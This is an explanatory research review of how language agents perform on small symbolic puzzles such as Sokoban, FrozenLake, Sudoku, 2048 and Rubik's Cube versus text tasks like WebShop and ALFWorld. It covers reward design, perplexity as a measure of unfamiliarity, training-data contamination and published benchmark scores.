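# Do language agents generalise to symbolic puzzles such as Sokoban, FrozenLake, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube?

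## What are language agents, and what are the puzzles and text tasks they are tested on?

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. The environment is a program that sets the agent a task. After each action, it returns the new situation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. For example, a language agent might search a shop's website, read the results and click on a product, or play a board game by typing "left" or "up".

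Many tests of such agents use tasks in ordinary language. In WebShop the agent buys a product on a simulated shopping site, and in ALFWorld it does chores in a house described only in text. Since 2025 several research groups have also tested agents on Sokoban, FrozenLake, Sudoku, 2048 and Rubik's Cube, which are symbolic puzzles whose states are symbols or numbers in a fixed layout. The versions they use are small, and a conventional search program solves most of them quickly, but language agents often do badly on them. Researchers disagree about why, and about how far skill in one environment carries over to another.

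### The agent loop

At each turn, the environment sends the state as text or, in some studies, as an image. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, with markers that let the environment extract the action. The environment applies the action and returns a reward and the next state, which the model reads along with the earlier turns. The run ends when the agent solves the task, fails permanently, or runs out of turns. Researchers call the run an episode and its record a trajectory.

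Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, write this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step. At turn t the agent's policy π (its way of choosing, here the language model itself) draws an action aₜ, given the state sₜ and the history so far. The environment then draws a reward rₜ and a new state sₜ₊₁ from a fixed rule P:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ, history), then (rₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

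In Sokoban, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, P is deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result. In 2048 and in FrozenLake with slippery ice, the result of a move depends partly on chance.

RAGEN is also the name of the paper's software framework for training and testing language agents. In its standard set-up, the model may send up to five moves in one turn and ten in an episode, and the episode stops after five turns. A reply without the required markers reduces the reward by 0.1.

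### Sokoban, with one episode worked through

In Sokoban the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, provided that square is free. The player cannot pull a box, or push one into a wall or another box. Here is a starting position on the usual 6×6 grid, from RAGEN's *Sokoban Environment*, a page of the framework's documentation:

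```
######
#__P_#
#_XO_#
###__#
######
######
```

`P` is the player, `X` a box, `O` a target, `#` a wall and `_` empty floor. During play, `√` is a box on its target and `S` is the player on a target square. The actions are Up, Down, Left and Right.

The box has to go one square to the right, so the player must first get to its left side. Left, Left and Down take the player there, and Right makes the push:

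```
######
#____#
#_P√_#
###__#
######
######
```

Now suppose the agent goes to the box by the shortest way, with Down and then Left. The first move puts the player on the target square, and the second pushes the box the wrong way:

```
######
#____#
#XPO_#
###__#
######
######
```

The box is now in a corner, with walls to its left and below. The puzzle can't be solved from here, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push the box right or up. Neither the grid nor the reward shows this. RAGEN gives +1 for pushing a box onto its target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing and −0.1 for every move, so the push into the corner gets −0.1, the same as a harmless move.

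The agent in the documentation did neither of these things. Its first turn was Left, Down, Up. Only Left had any effect, because Down tried to push the box into a wall and Up ran into the border. Its next turn, Left, Down, Right, solved the puzzle. It explained that turn as "Move towards the wall to avoid obstacles", which has nothing to do with the winning push. Wang, Wang and colleagues report a similar case and conclude that rewarding only the outcome can reinforce bad reasoning.

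Most studies use one box on a 6×6 grid as the easy version of Sokoban and add a second box for the hard version. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train on two boxes from the start. Larger boards, 8×8 or 10×10, test whether an agent can handle puzzles bigger than those it trained on.

### FrozenLake, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and 2048

FrozenLake is a walk across a grid to a goal (`G`) without falling into a hole (`O`). A small position looks like this:

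```
_O__
O___
G___
__P_
```

On ice that isn't slippery, Up, Left, Left reaches the goal. On slippery ice, each move goes the intended way with probability 1/3 and otherwise slides at a right angle to it, so all three moves go as intended with probability 1/27. An agent that sends one move at a time can see where it has landed and correct course, while one that sends all three together can't. The agent scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

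The game's instructions are rough. RAGEN's version reads "Forbid the whole and go to the target", evidently a garbling of "avoid the hole", and mentions that the ice is slippery without giving the odds of slipping. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same wording. It tests smaller models on a 4×4 grid and a larger model on a 6×6 grid, because the small grid was too easy for the larger model. Some of its experiments also add a sentence with the coordinates of the player, goal and holes, which lowers the text's perplexity (how unexpected it is to the model).

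Sudoku shrinks to a 4×4 grid. The agent fills the empty cells with the digits 1 to 4 so that no digit repeats in a row, a column or a 2×2 box. Chen and colleagues leave six cells empty, as here:

```
. . 1 4
1 4 . 3
4 2 . .
. 1 4 2
```

The second column already holds 4, 2 and 1, so its top cell must be 3. The agent enters this as "1,2,3", for row 1, column 2, value 3. The other five empty cells can be worked out the same way, without guessing.

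The cube and 2048 are additions by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*. Their cube is the 2×2 kind, with four stickers on each of six faces. The environment starts from a solved cube, makes one, two or three random turns, and leaves the agent to restore it. There are twelve possible moves: a quarter turn of any of the six faces, clockwise or anticlockwise. Unfolded flat, with each colour as a letter, a cube looks like this after one clockwise turn of the right face:

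```
    W G
    W G
O O G Y R R W B
O O G Y R R W B
    Y B
    Y B
```

One anticlockwise turn of the same face solves the cube. To see that from the letters, a solver has to work out which columns meet when the drawing is folded into a cube. If the cube is scrambled with three turns, a computer can still search for the solution easily, because there are only 12³ = 1,728 sequences of three moves.

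In 2048 the agent slides all the numbered tiles on a 4×4 grid in one direction, and two equal tiles that meet merge into their sum. For example, a row `2 2 . .` slid to the right becomes `. . . 4`. Each move adds one new tile, usually a 2, so the total on the board climbs slowly and reaching the 2048 tile takes more than 800 turns. Wang, Ma and colleagues allow 1,000 turns here and 25 in their other puzzles, with one action per turn. A whole game does not fit in the model's context window, so they show it a sliding window of five segments of the dialogue. They score the game as the largest tile divided by 2048, so a score of 0.5 means the agent built a 1024 tile, whereas 0.5 on their Sokoban means it solved half the puzzles.

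### WebShop and ALFWorld

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a mock shopping site from 1.18 million real products on amazon.com and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 requests for it. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The agent can only type a query on the search page and can only click buttons on the other three kinds of page, which list results, show a product or give further details. The buttons include products, sizes, colours, "next page", "back to search" and "buy".

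In RAGEN's version, the agent sees each page as a line of text. After a search for a beige 20-by-20-inch pillow cover, that line contains the request, a "Back to Search" button, the number of results (50), and product codes with their titles. A list of the permitted clicks follows. The agent has ten actions to buy something.

Buying ends the episode, and a formula grades the purchase:

reward = type match × (wanted attributes present + wanted options chosen + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (wanted attributes + wanted options + 1)

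The sneaker request has two attributes, "waterproof" and "soft sole", which the agent never sees labelled as attributes, and one option, the colour. A waterproof black-and-blue pair at 80 dollars with hard soles would match one attribute, the colour and the price limit, earning (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The type match lowers the score when the product is the wrong kind of thing, even if it shares attributes with the right kind, as butter and plant-based meat share "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO". WebShop's success rate counts only episodes with a reward of exactly 1, though any product that fits the request can earn it.

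ALFWorld, which Mohit Shridhar and colleagues presented in 2021, puts the agent in a household. In an example that Jiang and colleagues give, the agent stands in a room with a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves, a safe, a garbage can and a laundry hamper, and its task is to put a mug in a desk. The environment lists the 20 actions permitted at this point, which are going to any of the 18 places, checking the inventory and looking around. The description does not mention a mug, so the agent has to find one, remembering where it has already looked, and carry it to a desk. Other tasks involve cleaning, heating or cooling an object first. Jiang and colleagues give a reward of 10 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

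The text tasks are at least as complex as the puzzles. WebShop has far more possible states than a 6×6 Sokoban grid, and in both text tasks much of the environment is hidden from the agent. But in these tasks a model can directly use what it has learned from ordinary writing, such as that "good in the rain" means waterproof, or that a mug is more likely to be on a shelf than in a laundry hamper.

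### How researchers train agents and score them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce example texts, so it requires a source of examples. For Sokoban and FrozenLake, Wang, Wang and colleagues produced 1,000 training examples with a breadth-first search, which tries all one-move plans, then all two-move plans, and so on until one works. They then trained the model to write the next move of each solution.

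Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without examples. The model plays, the environment gives rewards, and training makes the behaviour that led to better results more likely. In each round of RAGEN's training, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 8 starting positions. One common algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to the others from the same start by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Another algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and scores attempts against that prediction.

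Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt, and Pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. For example, suppose two agents each attempt four puzzles eight times. The first agent solves one puzzle every time, another once, and the other two never. The second agent solves three of the puzzles three times each and the fourth never. Both succeed in 9 of 32 attempts, a Pass@1 of 28%. But the first agent's Pass@8 is 50% and the second's is 75%, because the second agent's successes are spread over more puzzles. If an agent makes the same attempt every time, its Pass@8 is the same as its Pass@1.

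The definitions vary a little. Chen and colleagues define Pass@1 as the success of the agent's most probable attempt, but they sample replies at random, so in practice it is the success rate of a single try. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the agent writes a note on each failed attempt and reads it before the next one, so its Pass@3 measures both how well it learns from failure and how varied its attempts are.

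### How the puzzles became a test bed

The puzzles are older than language agents. Ernő Rubik invented his cube in 1974, Sokoban was a Japanese video game of the early 1980s, Sudoku is common in newspapers, and Gabriele Cirulli released 2048 in 2014. FrozenLake comes from Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning environments that OpenAI published in 2016.

RAGEN packaged Sokoban, FrozenLake and WebShop together, with prompts, rewards and a training loop ready for language models. Its fourth environment, Bandit, is a choice between two named slot-machine arms. One always gives a reward of 0.15, and the other gives 1 a quarter of the time. Some later papers include Bandit in their averages, although it is not a grid puzzle. Chen and colleagues built on RAGEN's code to study Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku, and Wang, Ma and colleagues built on it to add 2048 and Rubik's Cube. *RAGEN-2* (Wang,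 Gui and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set to seven environments, including mathematics, web search and programming.

The test bed is still in use, though sometimes in modified form. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (November 2026) follows RAGEN in training a three-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, but changes the reward to 0.9 for getting every box onto a target and 0.1 for a correctly formatted reply because, according to the paper, the original values varied too widely. Differences in move limits matter more when comparing scores. An agent that needs twelve moves to solve a Sokoban puzzle fails under RAGEN's limit of ten but passes under Wang, Ma and colleagues' limit of 25.

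## In what sense are the puzzles unlike what the models were trained on?

Several of the studies above call the puzzles out-of-distribution, meaning unlike a model's training data. Checking this directly would require that data, which Alibaba has not released for Qwen2.5, the model family that most of these studies use. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead used an indirect measure, how well a model predicts the text of a puzzle, in *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL*, another version of their paper on exploration.

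### Perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of characters. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that did come. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens. If a model gives each token probability 1/7, the perplexity is 7, the same as for random guessing among seven options. One unlikely token can raise perplexity a lot. A two-token text with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32 has a perplexity of 8, although the model predicted the first token well.

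Chen and colleagues computed the average perplexity of the states in five environments for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They compared each puzzle's perplexity with the number of values one cell can take, which is seven in Sokoban. Wang, Ma and colleagues report the same five figures and add figures for Rubik's Cube and 2048. The last column gives the perplexity after Chen and colleagues add their sentence of coordinates, which in Sudoku lists the empty cells.

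| Environment | Perplexity | Baseline | With coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 187.1 | 6 | 15.4 |
| Sokoban | 163.9 | 7 | 19.6 |
| Rubik's Cube | 24.4 | 6 | – |
| 2048 | 15.9 | 12 | – |
| Sudoku | 15.5 | 5 | 7.3 |
| WebShop | 11.7 | vocabulary size | – |
| ALFWorld | 6.0 | vocabulary size | – |

A model's vocabulary typically has more than 30,000 tokens, so both text tasks are far below their baselines, while every puzzle is above its own. Both groups conclude that only the puzzles are out-of-distribution.

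For Sokoban the gap looks large. In a 6×6 grid, the 20 border cells are always wall. Knowing only that, and guessing uniformly among seven symbols for the other 16 cells, would give a perplexity of 7^(16/36), or about 2.4. A model with a perplexity of 163.9 is not limiting its predictions to the seven symbols that occur.

### Problems with the comparison

The result depends on using different baselines for the two kinds of task. Any fluent English has a perplexity far below 30,000, so this rule would count any environment that describes its states in ordinary sentences as familiar, even one with entirely invented rules. Sokoban's perplexity of 163.9 is also far below 30,000. The puzzle baseline, however, assumes a guesser who already knows which symbols can appear. ALFWorld builds its descriptions from templates, so a guesser who knew the templates would be certain of most of the words, and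 ALFWorld's 6.0 might well count as high by comparison.

The puzzle baseline is also correct only if each token covers one cell. Tokenisers often merge common runs of characters, so a row of six `#` signs may be a single token. If every token covered two cells, blind guessing would give 7² = 49. If every token covered three, it would give 7³ = 343, and 163.9 would be better than guessing. The true baseline for Sokoban is above 7, but nobody has reported its value.

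The puzzles don't form one group by absolute perplexity, since Sudoku and 2048 are much closer to WebShop than to FrozenLake. Lower perplexity also doesn't mean that a puzzle is easier. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solves 17.2% of FrozenLake grids but only 1.6% of Sudokus, although its perplexity on the Sudoku text is twelve times lower.

The drop in the last column is hard to interpret as well. The coordinates are added after the grid, so the average now includes many tokens of near-ordinary English. Suppose that the grid's perplexity stays at 163.9, and that the new sentence has ALFWorld's perplexity of 6.0 and supplies 64% of the tokens. The overall perplexity is then exp(0.36 × ln 163.9 + 0.64 × ln 6.0), or 19.7, almost the reported figure. The lower number therefore doesn't show that the grid has become more predictable to the model. Coordinates also barely change the untrained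 model's success rate on Sokoban, which is 15.7% with them and 16.3% without, though they help once reinforcement learning begins, provided that they are correct.

Perplexity also depends on the preceding text. By the second board of an episode, the model has already read the list of symbols and the first board, and a single move changes only two or three characters. The second board should therefore be much easier to predict than the first, but a single average per environment doesn't show this difference. All the figures come from one small model, and a larger model, or one with a different tokeniser, could give quite different results. Chen and colleagues call perplexity a proxy for how familiar the state strings are, which is a fair description, since the strings are only part of a puzzle.

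### Notation, rules and instances

Even if a model's training covered a game well, an environment may draw the game in symbols the model has never seen. The position may also be new to the model, even when the symbols are familiar. Perplexity mostly measures how unfamiliar the notation is.

RAGEN's notation is unusual. Sokoban players have long shared levels as text, with `@` for the player, `$` for a box and `.` for a target, whereas RAGEN uses `P`, `X` and `O`. In RAGEN, `O` also marks a square to reach in Sokoban but a square to avoid in FrozenLake. Other researchers use different symbols for the same games. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) draws its 3×3 FrozenLake with `H` for a hole and a blank space for safe ice. Changing the symbols would change the perplexity without changing the game.

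Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested how much notation affects a model's performance when it has the rules. They used 35 games, including chess, checkers and Pac-Man. They gave the models each game's complete rules in a formal logic language and a sequence of five moves, and asked for the resulting state. In a second round they replaced every meaningful name, such as "cell" or "capture", with a numbered placeholder, an unrelated dictionary word or a random string of letters and digits. The table gives the share of states that two of the models got exactly right.

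| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 39% |
| Random strings | 64% | 8% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58% | 8% |
| Dictionary words | 52% | 1% |

Unfamiliar names hurt both models, but the stronger one still got most states right. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original names and placeholders grew from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten. The most telling result is that random strings did less damage than ordinary English words, even though they are about the least predictable text there is. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that words like "chair" bring in meanings that conflict with the rules, while random strings are at least easy to tell apart. If so, improbability is not what makes a text hard to reason about. One limit of the experiment is that original names may also let a model recognise the game, so part of the loss may come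 from no longer knowing that it is chess.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that the probability of a text affected the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple tasks, but the probabilities of the inputs and outputs were so closely correlated that the main regression could not separate their effects. The two probabilities differ in the puzzles, where the input is an improbable grid and the output is a common word such as "Left". If the effect comes mainly from the output, it would not explain failures at Sokoban.

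Models can also become familiar with a puzzle's notation through their training data. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, which models receive as arrays of digits. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard colours in its reasoning, calling 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", although their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They conclude that the model's training data contained a great deal of ARC material. RAGEN's prompts and boards have been public since 2025, so models may become familiar with them too.

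The rules of most of the puzzles are not new. Sudoku, Sokoban, 2048 and Rubik's Cube all have guides, forums and solver programs online, and a model trained on web text has probably read many of them. Sudoku puzzles are also public in serialised form. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) trains on a download of over one million 9×9 puzzles, each written as a string of 81 digits with 0 for a blank. The prompts also state the main rules of Sokoban and Sudoku. A test of unfamiliar rules has to hide the rules or invent new ones. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* deletes the rules from the prompt, though a model may still recognise the game. *Witness* (2026) presents grid puzzles whose rules the player must discover.

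A particular position is more likely to be new to a model if the puzzle has many possible positions. *ProxyWar* (2026) lists 6.67 × 10²¹ states for ordinary Sudoku and about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ for 2048. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) uses similar counts to argue that overlap with training data is negligible for Sokoban and 2048. This argument is convincing for randomly generated boards, but less so for the original Sokoban levels, which fans have copied and solved online.

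The versions in these studies are much smaller than the standard puzzles. There are 288 complete 4×4 Sudoku grids and 8,008 ways to blank six cells, which makes at most 2.3 million puzzles. A 6×6 Sokoban with one box has at most 27.5 million starting positions, many of them unsolvable. Both numbers are far larger than the few thousand examples in a typical training run. But the cube has only 1,728 three-turn scrambles, fewer than the 4,000 recorded games per puzzle on which Wang, Ma and colleagues train their language models. Most of the cube positions in their tests have probably occurred in training. A high score on the cube shows that the model has learned the task, but not that it can handle new positions.

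### Other uses of "out-of-distribution"

Papers on these puzzles use "out-of-distribution" to mean several different things. For Chen and colleagues it means a state perplexity above the baseline. Wang, Ma and colleagues adopt that meaning, but they also apply the term to a test in which a model trained on pictures of FrozenLake plays Sokoban, so the game itself is unfamiliar. *A Training Data Recipe to Accelerate A\* Search with Language Models* (2024) uses it for larger boards. The model trains on 20×20 mazes and is tested on 30×30 mazes with the same rules and symbols. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes Sokoban as "more likely to be out-of-distribution for frontier models" than its other tasks. That is a judgement, because the models' training data is secret, and the models tested still solved 66.7% of its Sokoban puzzles on average.

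These claims can all be true at once, and none implies another. For example, a model can fail on a 30×30 maze even though it knows every symbol, and it can do well on Sokoban written in symbols it has never seen. A result on "out-of-distribution" puzzles is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these claims the study tested.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which can inflate its score. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a scale from Xu and colleagues (2024) that ranks contamination by severity, from information about the task up to the test items with their answers. By that standard, any model trained on a Sokoban guide has the mildest form of contamination.

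Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that the high perplexities contradict the concern about contamination. This is reasonable for exact copies of the boards, since a model that had memorised them would predict them easily. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) uses this idea to test for contamination by comparing the perplexity of test items with that of memorised text and clean text. A count of cell values provides neither baseline. Exact copies were also not the main concern, because the environments generate their boards at random.

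The more likely problem is that the models have trained on the same kind of puzzle. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training items that share a test item's underlying problem but not its wording. They found duplicates for 76% of CodeForces and 100% of MBPP, two programming benchmarks. The standard filters, which mostly compare strings, each removed at most 6.5% of these duplicates.

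Spiesberger and colleagues also examined ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles about who lives in which house. At least 49.5% of its test set was in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data word for word, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on exact copies of half the puzzles, its accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the half it had not seen. So practice on some puzzles improves performance on others of the same type, and a search for copied test items would not detect this effect.

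Developers now give models this kind of practice on purpose. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published over 100 programs that generate tasks for reinforcement learning, including Sokoban and both small and full-size Sudoku. They argue that generated tasks remove the worry about memorisation because no two instances are identical. *H²SD* (2026) claims only that such puzzles "reduce the risk of prior instance exposure". But a model can still be familiar with the rules and notation of a new instance. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), for example, the model trains on 1,200 puzzles per difficulty level and is tested on 96 from the same generators, so at most the test positions are new to it.

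Commercial models have also had such training. ByteDance trained *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 generated puzzles of 22 kinds, including mazes and Sudoku. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a line of work that introduces generated symbolic tasks before reinforcement learning starts. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, before most of this work, so its perplexities are a poor guide to what newer models were trained on.

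## How do agents score on the puzzles and on the text tasks?

Wang, Ma and colleagues published the widest set of scores for models that they had not trained on the puzzles. They ran ten such models on Sokoban, FrozenLake, Sudoku, 2048, Rubik's Cube and the slot-machine task Bandit. Some games had easier and harder versions, which brought the total to ten settings.

### Models without training on the puzzles

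The table gives the scores of five models. In this section, "untrained" means only that the experimenters did not train the model on the environment. The developers of the large models may well have trained them on similar puzzles.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, firm ice | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
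| FrozenLake, slippery ice | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Sokoban, one box | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Cube, one scrambling turn | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Cube, two turns | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Cube, three turns | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
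| 2048 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Bandit | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models, solved nearly all the Sudokus, non-slippery FrozenLake grids and one-box Sokoban boards. It solved 59% of the two-box Sokoban boards and between 16% and 31% of the Rubik's Cubes. Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters, solved few puzzles of any kind.

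Rubik's Cube accounts for three of the ten settings, so it counts three times as much as Sudoku in the averages. Bandit accounts for 42% of Qwen2.5-3B's total score, and Gemini scores lower on Bandit than Qwen2.5-3B does. Without Bandit, Qwen2.5-3B averages 0.12 and Gemini averages 0.59.

Some of the small models' successes are probably luck. Qwen2.5-3B did better on slippery ice than on firm ice, although slippery ice is harder for an agent with a plan. An agent that keeps walking into the edge of the lake stays where it is on firm ice until its turns run out, but on slippery ice it sometimes slides away and occasionally reaches the goal.

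He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, print a game that shows how basic the failures can be. One of their Qwen2.5 agents faced this Sokoban board, with the player `P` directly above the box `X` and the target `O` two squares below the box:

```
######
###P_#
###X_#
###__#
###O_#
######
```

Moving Down twice solves this Sokoban puzzle. The agent wrote that the target was directly above the player and sent Right, Up, which moved the player one square away from the box and then into a wall. On its next turn, it wrote that the box was now on the target, though the box had not moved. A player choosing moves at random would have sent Down, Down with probability 1/16.

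A player who turns faces at random has at least a 1/12 chance, or 8%, of undoing a one-turn scramble on the first move, and the 25-turn limit leaves 24 more turns in which to solve the cube by chance. The three smallest Qwen models, at 0.11 to 0.14, did about as well as random play. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.02 and GPT-5-nano 0.00, which is worse than random, although GPT-5-nano solved every Sudoku. A player who knew that the cube was one turn from solved could solve it in at most 23 turns without understanding it, by trying each of the twelve turns and reversing the ones that failed. Gemini's 0.31 is therefore a poor result on the easiest cubes. Its 0.16 on three-turn scrambles is relatively more impressive, because random play would rarely solve those.

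In 2048, all five models score 0.125 because the largest tile each of them built was 256. This measure is too coarse to separate them, since their average returns ranged from 557 for Qwen2.5-3B to 3,864 for DeepSeek-V3. Under the game's usual scoring, merging 2s up to a 256 earns about 1,800 points, so Qwen2.5-3B can't have reached that tile in most of its games, and its 256 is probably from its best one.

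Two-box Sokoban is harder to judge. Gemini scored 0.59, compared with 0.97 with one box, but a small conventional neural network that Wang, Ma and colleagues trained only on the two-box game reached just 0.50. The same kind of network solved at least 81% of the cubes at every depth. So two-box Sokoban, under these rules and limits, is hard for learning systems in general, while the cube is hard mainly for language models.

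### Pictures, longer puzzles and the models of 2026

All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025. The published scores for their late-2026 successors come from other versions of the puzzles, so they can't be compared directly with the scores in the table.

The closest study, *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested models on images of 6×6 Sokoban boards and of non-slippery FrozenLake grids. It ran 128 test cases three times.

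| Model | Sokoban, images | FrozenLake, images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.97 on one-box Sokoban and 1.00 on non-slippery FrozenLake in text, but only 0.58 and 0.78 on the image versions. Differences in boards and turn limits may explain some of that gap, but a model that misreads an image is also likely to fail however well it plans. The ranking of models also changes between games. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is near the top on FrozenLake but well behind GPT-5 on Sokoban.

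Liu and colleagues also ran these models on tasks with no symbol grid. In one, a simulated robot arm has to deal with a drawer. All six commercial models they tested (the five in the table and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored zero on it.

*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tests the newest models as agents on long visual puzzles from six games, with 16 objectives in all. An agent completes an objective only if it solves every level in it within one episode. GPT-6 Astra completed 91.7% of objectives in each of the benchmark's two settings. GPT-6 Sol completed 82.8% and 80.0%, and GPT-6 Luna 33.9% and 36.1%. An agent that can complete these objectives would probably also solve most 4×4 Sudokus and small Sokoban boards, but this is an inference, and it is weaker for the Rubik's Cube.

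Some results from the same autumn are very poor. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested three vision-language models, a Claude, a Kimi and a Qwen, each on 50 grid mazes between 8×8 and 14×14. Together they solved 6 of 150. Each maze they solved had a shortest path of 45 actions or fewer, no switch-operated gate and no distracting object. The agents mostly got stuck early, and an automatic check for lack of progress ended 139 of the episodes. In half the episodes, the agent never came within 47.5 actions of the goal. The study tests two newer frontier models separately. These mazes need many more moves than the small puzzles do, so the failures don't indicate how the same models would do on a 6×6 Sokoban.

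### Does perplexity predict difficulty?

If unfamiliar text were the main obstacle, the puzzles with the highest perplexity should have the lowest scores. The scores of Wang, Ma and colleagues allow a rough test. The table shows each puzzle's perplexity, measured with Qwen2.5-1.5B, next to the average scores of that model and Gemini 2.5 Pro across the puzzle's difficulty settings. It leaves out 2048, where the score is not a success rate.

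| Puzzle | Perplexity | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 187.1 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Sokoban | 163.9 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Rubik's Cube | 24.4 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Sudoku | 15.5 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, tends to score higher on puzzles with higher perplexity, as in Chen and colleagues' own scores for FrozenLake and Sudoku. Its rank correlation between perplexity and score, which can range from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order, is 0.8, while the theory predicts a value near −1. For Gemini the correlation is −0.2, which is close to no relation. Dividing each perplexity by the number of values a cell can take, as the original comparison with random guessing suggests, does not change the order of the four puzzles.

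Four puzzles are too few to establish a trend in either direction, since one random ordering in six would give a correlation of 0.8 or more. But they do show that perplexity does not reliably predict how well agents score, most clearly on the Rubik's Cube. Its perplexity is about an eighth of FrozenLake's, yet every large model that solved at least 84% of the firm-ice grids failed on more than two thirds of the cubes.

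Puzzles can also get much harder without a change in notation. Gemini scores 0.97 on Sokoban boards with one box and 0.59 on boards with two, although both use the same symbols. Its score on Rubik's Cube falls from 0.31 after one turn to 0.16 after three, with the cube written in the same six letters each time.

The small model scores high on FrozenLake because a player moving at random sometimes reaches the goal, whereas random guesses almost never fill in six Sudoku cells correctly. A better test of the theory would compare the same boards in two notations and measure both perplexity and score. Chen and colleagues came close to this by adding coordinates to Sokoban, which lowered its perplexity but did not help the untrained model.

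### The same model on both kinds of task

Showing a gap between puzzles and text tasks requires scores for the same model on both. *Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports these for six untrained models on 6×6 Sokoban with one box and on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Each model wrote out some reasoning before every action. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Sokoban | ALFWorld |
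|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0 | 55.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.3 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.6 | 62.5 |

Only two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, were clearly better at the text task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were better at the puzzle, by 24 and 34 points. If symbol grids were simply harder input for language models, all six should have done better at the text task.

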